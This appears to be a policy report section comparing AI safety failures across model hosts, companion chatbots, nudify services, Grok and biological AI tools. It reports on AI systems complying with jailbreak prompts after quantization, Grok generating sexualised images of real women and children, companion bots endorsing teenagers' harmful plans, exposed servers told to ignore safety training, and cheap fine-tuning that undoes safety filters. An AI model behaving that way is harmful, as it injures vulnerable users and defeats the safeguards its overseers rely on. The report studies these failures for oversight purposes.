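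Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at the best of 15 hosts and below 40% at the worst, according to The Decoder. Epoch counted a question as wrong if the host still returned an error after three retries, so part of the gap comes from unreliable service rather than wrong answers. Other hosts cut replies short or allowed less text than they advertised. Hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones. This matters for safety because app builders may adopt a model in its first weeks.

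The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) began the most recent comparison in August. It runs the official weights itself as a reference and counts tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long texts equally. It repeats each test three or ten times to separate real differences from chance. For GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on scientific reasoning. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference.

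The cost of completing the same test task with gpt-oss-120b varied by up to 10.5 times across 15 hosts, according to Artificial Analysis. An app builder can therefore save a lot by switching hosts, and may do so without repeating its safety tests.

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted models in late 2025 and found hosts that reported success but returned an empty reply, a failure that is hard for an app to notice. If an app used such a host to screen posts and treated an empty reply as "no problem found", harmful posts would get through. Li and several colleagues work for AI Ping, a service that chooses between hosts for its customers and so benefits from evidence that hosts differ.

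### Refusals after quantization

None of these comparisons measured how often each service refuses dangerous requests. The closest evidence comes from researchers who quantized small models themselves.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of six models and various quantization formats. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in Llama-3.2-1B after compression with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method. The model's quality score rose by more than eight points, so a host that checked only quality would have approved the compressed version.

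Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it became more cautious but not better at recognising harm. However, when Kaya forced Qwen2.5-3B to begin with a few words of a compliant reply, it continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, up from 18.0% at full precision. A third model showed no significant change.

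To find out why rounding changed the model's behaviour, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. On average, the random errors had almost no effect, while reversing the real errors reversed the change in behaviour. The particular pattern of rounding matters, so a customer can't tell from a label such as "4-bit" whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

Individual replies are also a poor guide to a model's overall refusal rate. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that with a 4-bit cache, Mixtral-8x7B complied with 15.8% of the harmful requests it had refused before, yet its overall refusal rate rose slightly. Kaya found similar reversals in 8-bit models whose overall rate had not clearly changed, and attributes them to replies close to the boundary between refusing and complying. The 2-bit results are harder to dismiss because Gemma-2-9B's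 refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%.

Kaya and Kadadekar tested models with up to about seven billion parameters, and the large models that commercial hosts serve may respond differently. Researchers could check this by sending the same harmful and harmless requests to every host of GLM-5.2 and to a reference copy.

### Servers left open to the internet

People also run models on their own computers with Ollama, a free program that accepts requests only from the same machine by default. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by the security research team SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. A little over 30% were in China, and the US, Germany and France were among the other countries with the most hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026).

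Far fewer hosts were available at any one time. About 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations, and 36% of hosts appeared only once. Home internet addresses often change, so some of the hosts that appeared once may be machines already counted under another address.

About 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which could let a stranger reach other software or private files through the model. Anyone could also use an unprotected host to write spam or phishing messages while the owner paid for the electricity. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. That is about 0.1% of the total, but the scan could detect instructions only on hosts that revealed them.

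The scan measured exposure, so it could not show who used the hosts, what they asked for or how much harm resulted. It also missed servers behind a firewall and those running other programs. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 16–19% of hosts, depending on the method.

Most of the hosts ran small models, many from older families such as Llama and Qwen2, which are much less capable than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nearly half had a model in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format that changed refusal rates by less than three points in Kadadekar's tests and did not shift either model Kaya tried it on. On these machines, the lack of access control is probably a bigger problem than quantization.

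### Who is answerable, and what a certificate could check

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The model's developer, the host and the company that built the chatbot can each blame another. The developer published sound weights, but the host shortened the context window, so the pharmacy's safety instructions dropped out of a long conversation. The company that built the chatbot had tested it only on another host.

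A sensible rule would make each party responsible for what it controls. The developer would publish the right template, recommended settings and reference results with the weights. The host would be responsible for precision, text limits, tool-call software and any filters it promises, and would have to disclose changes. The app builder would be responsible for choosing the host and testing the finished product on it. In the pharmacy case, the host would bear most of the blame if it had hidden the shorter context, and the builder would bear most of it if the host had disclosed it.

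The frontier laws do little to assign these duties. Even in Europe, a host that quantizes a model uses far too little computation to count as the model's provider. SentinelLABS describes the result as a "governance inversion", in which a few laboratories make the models that everyone depends on while accountability is spread across thousands of operators.

Moonshot AI has voluntarily taken on some of the work. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader set of six checks, released with Kimi K2.6. The checks don't cover refusals, and running all six takes about 15 hours on 16 chips, or roughly $480 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Moonshot has also promised a public leaderboard of hosts. It gives hosts early access to new models and helps fix the free serving programs, which can improve many hosts at once.

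A certificate for hosts would need to cover both fidelity and safety, because the two can conflict. A host that reproduced Kimi K3.1 Pro perfectly would pass a fidelity test, even though the model refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. If the host added an effective filter, it might fail the same test on dangerous prompts, because its replies would differ from the original model's. An assessor should therefore test fidelity on ordinary requests and measure safety separately, using both harmful and harmless prompts and counting the model's refusals apart from the host's blocks. The assessor would also have to inspect how the host detects abuse and bans accounts, which outsiders can't test well.

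The certificate should apply to one model at one host and expire quickly, since hosts change their software. Assessors would need to test from ordinary accounts without warning, or a host could give them better service than its customers get. Some hosts might send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. If they sent 2%, an assessor who could recognise every substituted reply would still need about 150 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work showing that someone can train a weaker model to fool such audits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, cautions that passing a statistical test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the replies sampled.

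Commercial hosts might accept all this to win customers, but the owners of exposed Ollama servers aren't selling anything and may not know that strangers can use their machines. If Ollama required a password by default whenever someone opened a server to the internet, that would help more of these owners than a certificate would.

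## Companion chatbots and sexual-image generators

Tests of models and hosts do not cover the finished products that people use. Small companies and the largest AI developers both offer companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, and image tools that can turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual picture. These two markets therefore give some direct evidence on k, the relative failure rate.

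### Teenagers in crisis

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots, including 15 companions and 10 general assistants. A researcher posed as a teenager in three scenarios with each chatbot, for a total of 75 conversations. The scenarios were adapted from medical teaching cases and concerned suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians rated the replies from 1 to 3 for appropriateness, empathy and clarity, without knowing which chatbot had written them. They also noted whether the chatbot recognised that the teenager needed care from someone else, and whether it named a specific resource such as a helpline.

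The published results count successes. Turned into failures, they look like this:

| Failure | Companions (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the need for further care | 60% | 10% | 6.0 |
| Reply not rated fully appropriate | 78% | 17% | 4.7 |
| Named no specific resource | 89% | 27% | 3.3 |
| Not given the top rating for empathy | 58% | 7% | 8.7 |
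| Not given the top rating for clarity | 29% | 3% | 8.7 |

On the first three measures, which bear most directly on safety, companions failed 3.3 to 6 times as often as general assistants. But the samples are small. General assistants missed the need for further care in only three conversations, and a standard 95% interval for the ratio on that measure runs from 2 to 18. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats conversations with the same chatbot as independent.

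The study also compares kinds of product, not sizes of company. The two are often related, since the median companion had 1.8 million visits a month and the median general assistant had 152 million. But Meta and xAI offer companion characters too, and a chatbot designed to stay in character and please its user may handle a crisis badly whoever built it. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a pilot study, offers some support for this. Two companion bots endorsed fictional teenagers' harmful plans 58% of the time, compared with 25% for eight bots playing a therapist. None of the ten was acting as a general assistant, so the difference between companions and general assistants can't explain the gap. The companion figure is based on only 12 replies, however.

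General assistants did better than companions, but not necessarily well. Brewster told Science News (*As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*) that the quality of the advice was hard to judge without clinicians for comparison. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, found that chatbots on every platform it tested missed clear signs of mental health crises. The research review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that newer models respond much better to explicit statements about suicide. It also cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, in which a chatbot gave a fictional 13-year-old harmful answers 44% of the time.

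A large developer's specialised health product can also fail. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The first independent evaluation found that it failed to send users to medical care in more than half of emergencies and gave inconsistent suicide alerts (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*). The evaluation included no small developer's product, so it doesn't provide a newer value of k.

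AI toys can combine a small company's product with a frontier developer's model. In November 2025 the American consumer group U.S. PIRG tested several toys that talk with children. One, a teddy bear called Kumma, was made by the small company FoloToy and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told the testers where to find dangerous household objects and discussed sexual topics in long conversations. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. This failure counts as below the frontier if it is classified by the company that made the toy, but not if it is classified by the model the toy ran on.

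### The lawsuits over deaths

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case and several others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms, and no court had ruled on whether the chatbot caused the deaths. By then Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots.

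The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. According to This Is Tucson, they allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Seven more suits against the company followed that November, four of them over suicides. In March 2026 the father of a Florida man sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had fed delusions that led to his son's death.

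The number of suits can't show which developer fails more often, for the same reasons that incident counts can't. A large assistant could have a higher total simply because it has more users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. If ChatGPT missed the need for further care one time in ten, like the general assistants in Brewster's study, it would fail 120,000 of them.

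Companions missed it six times in ten, so they would fail as many people only if 200,000 of their users were in that state each week. If the signs were as common among their users as among ChatGPT's, companions would need 133 million weekly users to reach 200,000. Character.AI, one of the largest, has reported about 20 million monthly users. Distress may well be more common among companion users than among users of general assistants, which would lower the number of users needed, but nobody has published figures showing by how much.

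### Companion laws that cover every operator

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot in the state, whether or not they trained the model, so it covers small companion-app companies that the state frontier laws leave out. If a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. The operator must also publish and follow a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the bot isn't human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 in damages per violation.

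*When Compliance Is Not Safety*, a critique of companion-chatbot regulation, argues that rules of this kind rely too much on reminders that the bot is artificial. A distressed teenager who knows this may still feel attached to it. The critique proposes requiring standardised, repeated tests to show that a bot recognises warning signs and responds well. SB 243 requires operators to have a crisis procedure, but not to pass an independent test before launching a bot. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. Those reports won't count conversations in which a bot missed the warning signs, so they won't show how often bots fail to recognise them.

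The effect of a law that covers every operator still depends on which ones regulators investigate. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children from harm. They were Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, the only companion specialist. Brewster and colleagues, who did not search for obscure companion chatbots, found 15 popular ones.

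### Nudify services and models of real people

"Nudify" tools use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual picture. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites that could do this. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, though someone who used several sites may be counted more than once. Only two of the 163 sites accessible from Britain verified that users were adults.

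The institute, a think tank that studies online harm, included face-swapping services and general image editors that lacked safeguards. This may explain why its ten busiest sites averaged about 54 million visits a month, while Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted a little over 10 million in October 2025 for ten leading nudify sites. Estimates of the market's size depend heavily on whether they cover only tools built for abuse or every tool that allows it.

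The same problem affects figures for phone apps. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph, with 38 in both. The watchdog group tested them on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. The apps had 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million, but many were general photo or video editors, so the totals include harmless use. The Polish developer of one, a dressing-up app with over 10 million downloads, said it had never intended this use and strengthened its filters within days.

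People can also download derivative models made to depict one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 such models on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, with 14.9 million downloads in about two years. Of about 2,000 models examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Most of the subjects were famous, but one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Almost half of the uploaders on Civitai had shared only one of these models, while a single user had shared 975.

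Hawkins and colleagues counted models rather than pictures. Not every model of a celebrity is for sexual images, but one downloaded copy can produce any number of pictures. The underlying models came from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two companies below the frontier. After the study appeared, Civitai committed to removing deepfakes of identifiable people, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025).

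### Grok in January 2026

xAI, a frontier developer with a failing grade for safety, owns the social network X and has built its chatbot Grok into it. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to sexualise photographs of real women and children, and Grok posted the results in public. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that it posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Estimates of how many were sexual vary with the definition:

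| Estimate | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% | 3.0 million in 11 days |

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a separate collection of more than 20,000 images. All three estimates classify pictures by how they look, so they can't establish how many showed a real person who had not agreed. Some users will have edited photographs of themselves or created imaginary people.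 The counts also omit Grok's separate app. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people used that app to make sexual images of children.

X limited image requests to paying users on about January 8. A week later it said that Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue concluded that Grok appeared to have stopped complying with such requests, but *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a later study that examined the images themselves, found that it had not. In 1,526 (about 3%) of the 50,041 public conversations from February and March in which Grok made an image, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had provided it.

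The 3% and the January figures use different definitions, but that difference is too small to explain the whole fall. The remaining abuse was concentrated among a minority of users. Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 cases to 839 users, and 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases. Banning people after a first offence could therefore have prevented much of this abuse.

xAI's restrictions did not reach every product that used its model. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found that Grok's own app refused to undress women, but a small app from a developer in Tokyo did so using Grok. The developer said that he had no idea the model could produce such pictures, and tightened his settings. Both companies could have prevented this failure, xAI by filtering requests from other companies' apps and the Tokyo developer by testing his product.

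### Comparing Grok with the small services

Grok's output is better compared with that of other services that generate fake sexual images than with the contents of a forum. Conger and colleagues compare it with MrDeepFakes, once one of the largest forums for such images, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak. Grok produced far more in days than the forum had gathered in years, but the forum held only videos that people chose to publish, and most fake images never reach one.

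None of those services publishes how many images it makes, but their traffic allows a rough comparison with Grok. The 181 sites together would have matched CCDH's figure of three million Grok images within a month if one in 13 visitors had made a single image, or within a year if one in 160 had. The busiest site, with nine million visitors a month, would have needed about one image from every visitor to match Grok over the same 11 days. Grok therefore probably made more sexualised images in January than any single service, but the small services together probably made more over the year.

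A count of images doesn't measure how much harm each one did. Grok often posted its pictures in reply to a woman's own post, where she and her followers would see them, but many showed her in swimwear or underwear rather than nude. Nudify services typically make explicit nudes, which a customer may keep private or share around a school. A fair comparison would count pictures of real people who had not consented, apply the same definition to large and small services, and record how explicit each picture was and how many people saw it. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of harmless images each service made.

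Researchers can't do this without help from the companies. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked an attempt by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch to study sexual images on the platform. Users also move between large and small services, so some of the people who used Grok in January would otherwise have used another service. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, found that users there shared links to Grok and Meta AI as well as to purpose-built nudify sites.

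### Takedowns and bans

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms of any size that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty the FTC enforces. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which researchers reported nonconsensual sexual images to X. X removed none of them within three weeks, but it acted quickly when the researchers complained of copyright infringement instead.

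The Act concerns publication, so it doesn't directly stop a service from making a picture and privately delivering it to a customer. Some states have also banned creating such pictures. But *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviews 63 state laws and finds that several don't make clear who counts as the creator. It could be the user, the app or the company that trained the model. England and Wales made it a crime in February 2026 to create such an image of an adult without consent, and the British government has said it will outlaw supplying tools designed for the purpose. That ban would cover a dedicated nudify site, but xAI could argue that it designed Grok for other purposes.

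Early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. MrDeepFakes closed within a week of the Take It Down Act passing the House of Representatives, after a service provider dropped it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other forums before and after these events. They used trends in other pornography to predict how much fake material people would have posted anyway, and found that the actual amount stayed at or above the prediction on all three. However, image tools were improving quickly, which would have increased fakes but not other pornography, so the method can't separate displaced users from general growth. The data end in September 2025, eight months before the Act's removal duty began.

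Authorities have acted against both nudify sites and Grok. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California. After the Grok episode, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X, and regulators in Britain and California began their own. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) reports that xAI's later safety measures led to some bans being lifted. One company, xAI, changed the output of Grok, the largest known source of sexual deepfakes, within weeks, whereas the San Francisco suit covered fewer than a tenth as many sites as researchers found in 2026.

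### App stores, payment firms and other gatekeepers

Small services depend on larger companies to reach customers, and those companies can act without a new law. After the Tech Transparency Project's January report, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31. In April, about 40% of the top results for related searches in both stores were apps that could still digitally undress women. Some of these apps appeared in paid advertisements, and 31 were rated suitable for minors. By June, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could no longer find such apps with the search terms it had used in March. The stores' rules had prohibited these apps all along, but it took repeated outside investigations to get the stores to enforce them.

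Apple and Google treated the largest developer differently. Three US senators and a coalition of advocacy groups asked them to remove X and Grok in January, but both companies kept the apps in their stores. An app store can drop a small photo editor with few consequences, but removing X would have angered many users and its owner, Elon Musk. Gatekeepers such as app stores may therefore be most useful against the small companies that regulators find hardest to reach.

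Websites are harder for gatekeepers to deal with than apps. More than half of visits to the ten busiest nudify sites came from people who went directly to the address, and under 4% came from social media, so banning advertisements would not cut off existing customers. Acting through hosting companies looks more promising. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or delivery for 62 of 85 sites, and that Google's sign-in worked on 53. Payment firms have less control than the logos on these sites suggest, because some "card" payments go through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* found that the services were still adapting in March 2026 despite regulation and moderation.

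### A range for k

The 2025 study supports a k of about 3 to 6 for companion chatbots, though its data on recognising the need for care are compatible with anything from 2 to 18. These estimates hold only if companions are representative of below-frontier products and general assistants are representative of frontier ones. If companion design causes most of the gap, k for developer size alone could be close to 1. The chatbots in the study are also well over a year old, and developers have since changed many of them.

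Whether a k of that size matters depends on u, the below-frontier share of use. By the formula in the first section, companions would cause most of the failures if they had more than 14% of the relevant conversations at a k of 6, or more than 23% at a k of 3.3. If every chatbot in Brewster's study had the median traffic for its group, companions would have had less than 2% of visits. To cause most of the failures, they would then need to fail about 56 times as often, or a far larger share of their visits would need to come from people in crisis.

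For image tools, k depends on which large developer is used for comparison, and when. If every picture from a dedicated nudify service counted as a harmful failure, the highest possible rate, k would be only about 1.5 to 2.4 compared with Grok in early January, when 41% to 65% of Grok's images were sexualised. It would be about 33 compared with Grok in February and March. Neither figure applies to OpenAI or Google, whose failure rates nobody has measured in the same way. However, Ding and colleagues cite reporting that people have used ChatGPT and Gemini to put women from photographs into bikinis.

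Better estimates would need a study that separates the effect of product design from the effect of developer size. Researchers could put Brewster's scenarios to companions and general assistants from both large and small developers, and record which model each product runs on. With ten products in each of these four groups and ten conversations per product, they would have 400 transcripts, about five times as many as the original study.

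## Biological AI tools built by academic groups

The view that catastrophic risk comes only from the largest developers can be tested against biological AI tools, but not against companion chatbots and nudify services, which mostly harm people one at a time. University groups build most biological AI tools, usually with little computation, and some of the tools could help a person make a pathogen more dangerous. In July 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on biosecurity risks*, which warned that a skilled person using such tools could cause a pandemic-scale event. Its signatories included staff of Anthropic and of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience.

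### What the tools do and who builds them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines its shape and function. Some biological AI tools predict properties such as a protein's shape or the effect of a change in its sequence. Others design molecules, such as a new protein that binds to a chosen target or a new stretch of DNA. Many work much like language models but learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text.

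Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes 1,196 models released since September 2024. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, commissioned the survey. Universities built the vast majority, though companies are more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable. The United States and China account for more than half. The survey has little information on what drug companies build for their own use.

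Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. The available estimates of training computation range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. The smallest of these runs would take about four minutes on the H100 chip used for the earlier cost estimate, and the largest used a hundredth of the computation set as California's threshold. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the supply of good biological data than on computation, so a dangerous tool need not be expensive.

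President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin and colleagues, 2025). That threshold, 10²³ operations, would have covered only the largest tools, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) checked 18 American and British laws, policies and guidance documents for *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a short review written at a hackathon. None of the documents created an enforceable duty when a model produces a protein design. The relevant rules apply later, when somebody orders DNA or begins certain kinds of laboratory research.

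### The Global Risk Index

The best-known attempt to identify the dangerous tools is the 2025 Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a set of slides from RAND Europe, explains how the team chose its sample. A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested 196 and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131 from 76 countries. The team shortlisted 367 that might be among the most capable, then picked 57 for full assessment, aiming for a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

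The team scored each tool on how much its capabilities could help with misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that eight of the 13 tools in the top category (61.5%) were fully open source.

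The team deliberately picked the 57 tools from the most capable, so the 23% doesn't apply to all 1,131. The team didn't fully assess the other 310 tools on its shortlist, so 13 isn't the total number of dangerous tools. The share of Red tools that are open partly reflects the scoring, which counted availability towards a tool's rating. An open tool was therefore more likely to be Red than a restricted one with the same capabilities.

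According to Chan and colleagues, the index found no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and how accessible the tool was. If developers had been holding back the more dangerous tools, those tools should have been harder to get. However, outsiders can't check the individual ratings because the index doesn't name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues take this to be a deliberate precaution against helping people who want to misuse the tools.

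The index is a snapshot of a field that changes quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor that will assess new tools as they appear, give governments more detail than it gives the public, and offer developers a calculator for assessing their own tools.

Other updates from 2026 are less alarming than the index's colour codes might suggest. NTI's spring review of biological tools found "steady, incremental progress". In August, RAND published a strategy for preventing AI-assisted biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes its lead author, Steph Guerra, as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra was more worried about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about drug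 companies' proprietary ones, which already have restricted access.

These judgements are based on little evidence. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a 2026 forum post, argues that researchers still lack basic measurements of what the tools can do and how fast they are improving. Researchers have tested general-purpose models much more.

### How few tools have safeguards

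Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of the frontier language models in its survey, but for only 1.4% (about 17) of the other models. Developers of biological tools also rarely check for dangers before release. Developers reported a risk assessment or a test for dangerous capabilities for only 3% of all the models in the survey, and most of those were frontier language models.

Many of the models behind the 1.4% figure need no safeguards, because they do things such as predicting whether a drug will bind to its target. The share of dangerous tools that have safeguards would be more useful, but calculating it would require combining the index's ratings with Epoch AI's data on safeguards, and neither group publishes the necessary details. Epoch AI used a language model to extract information from most papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the language model found, but probably not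 every paper where it found none, so the true figure could be somewhat higher than 1.4%.

Chatbot safeguards are also hard to transfer to these tools. A chatbot can refuse a request based on what the user seems to want, but a protein model receives only a sequence and returns a sequence or a score. Chan and colleagues conclude that most of the protection has to come from outside the model, above all from control over who can use it. Few developers keep that control; in Epoch AI's survey, 3.8% of models were available only through an API.

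### Leaving out sensitive training data

Some developers have left sensitive data out of training to try to make their tools safe enough to publish. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a model of DNA, without the genomes of certain viruses, including those that infect humans. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, did something similar for its open version.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers including AISI staff, compared protein models trained with and without data on viral proteins, in five sizes from eight million to three billion parameters. Leaving the data out made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins.

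The effect was stronger in larger models. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, unfiltered models improved steadily with size. Models trained without the viral data got 99% of that improvement on other proteins but only 36% on viral ones, with a 95% interval of 13% to 60%. Most of the lost performance on this task came from a single family of viruses, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference.

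Further training undid the protection, restoring the lost performance in models of every size for no more than about $80 of computing time each. The largest model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations to train, by the approximation used earlier for DeepSeek's V3. Restoring its performance took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹, or 0.4% as many. A person doing this would also need suitable data and some skill in machine learning, so the full cost is higher than $80, but money would not be much of an obstacle.

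The study didn't measure the ability to design something dangerous, which is different from performance on these tests. But its findings are consistent with work on published models. Chan and colleagues cite one study in which further training gave Evo 2 a modest ability that its developers had tried to prevent, and another in which testers often got ESM3 to reproduce material that its developers had removed. They also describe a newer technique that alters a model's weights to make further training less effective, but well-informed attackers still recovered some of the blocked capabilities.

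Filtering is therefore a reasonable precaution against casual misuse, and it has little effect on legitimate users unless they study viruses. But it doesn't make a tool safe to publish if the tool would be dangerous without the filter. The same doubt applies to Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, because Maiwald and colleagues estimate from earlier work that reversing a filter in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters would also cost less than $100.

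### Expertise, laboratory work and help for novices

A common reply to these concerns is that a design on a computer harms nobody. Someone has to choose the right tool, judge its output, make the physical material and test it, and most designs fail at one of these steps. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, found that biological models had only a limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which anyone used AI to design a new human pathogen and then showed in a laboratory that it worked.

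This makes the tools much less useful to an amateur. It is less of an obstacle for trained biologists, who already have the skills and may have a laboratory. A chatbot that explains basic techniques adds little to what they know, but a specialised tool may let them do something new. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024), Halstead argued that the tools might pose greater risks than chatbots and would probably need a separate policy.

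The opposing argument is that novices far outnumber experts, so a general-purpose model that guides novices could add more risk. Trials give this mixed support. In a randomised study of 153 people that Chan and colleagues describe, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though the novices made modest gains on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In these studies, the models helped much more with digital work than with physical work. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and one later analysis argues that people exaggerate how hard the laboratory skills are to acquire.

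General-purpose agents may also make the specialised tools easier to use. A RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), tested seven agents and found that they could choose biological tools and begin to operate them. That could lower the expertise a person needs, though the study covered only these first steps. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise attributes the most immediate risk to general-purpose models and open biological tools together, because both lower barriers for inexperienced people.

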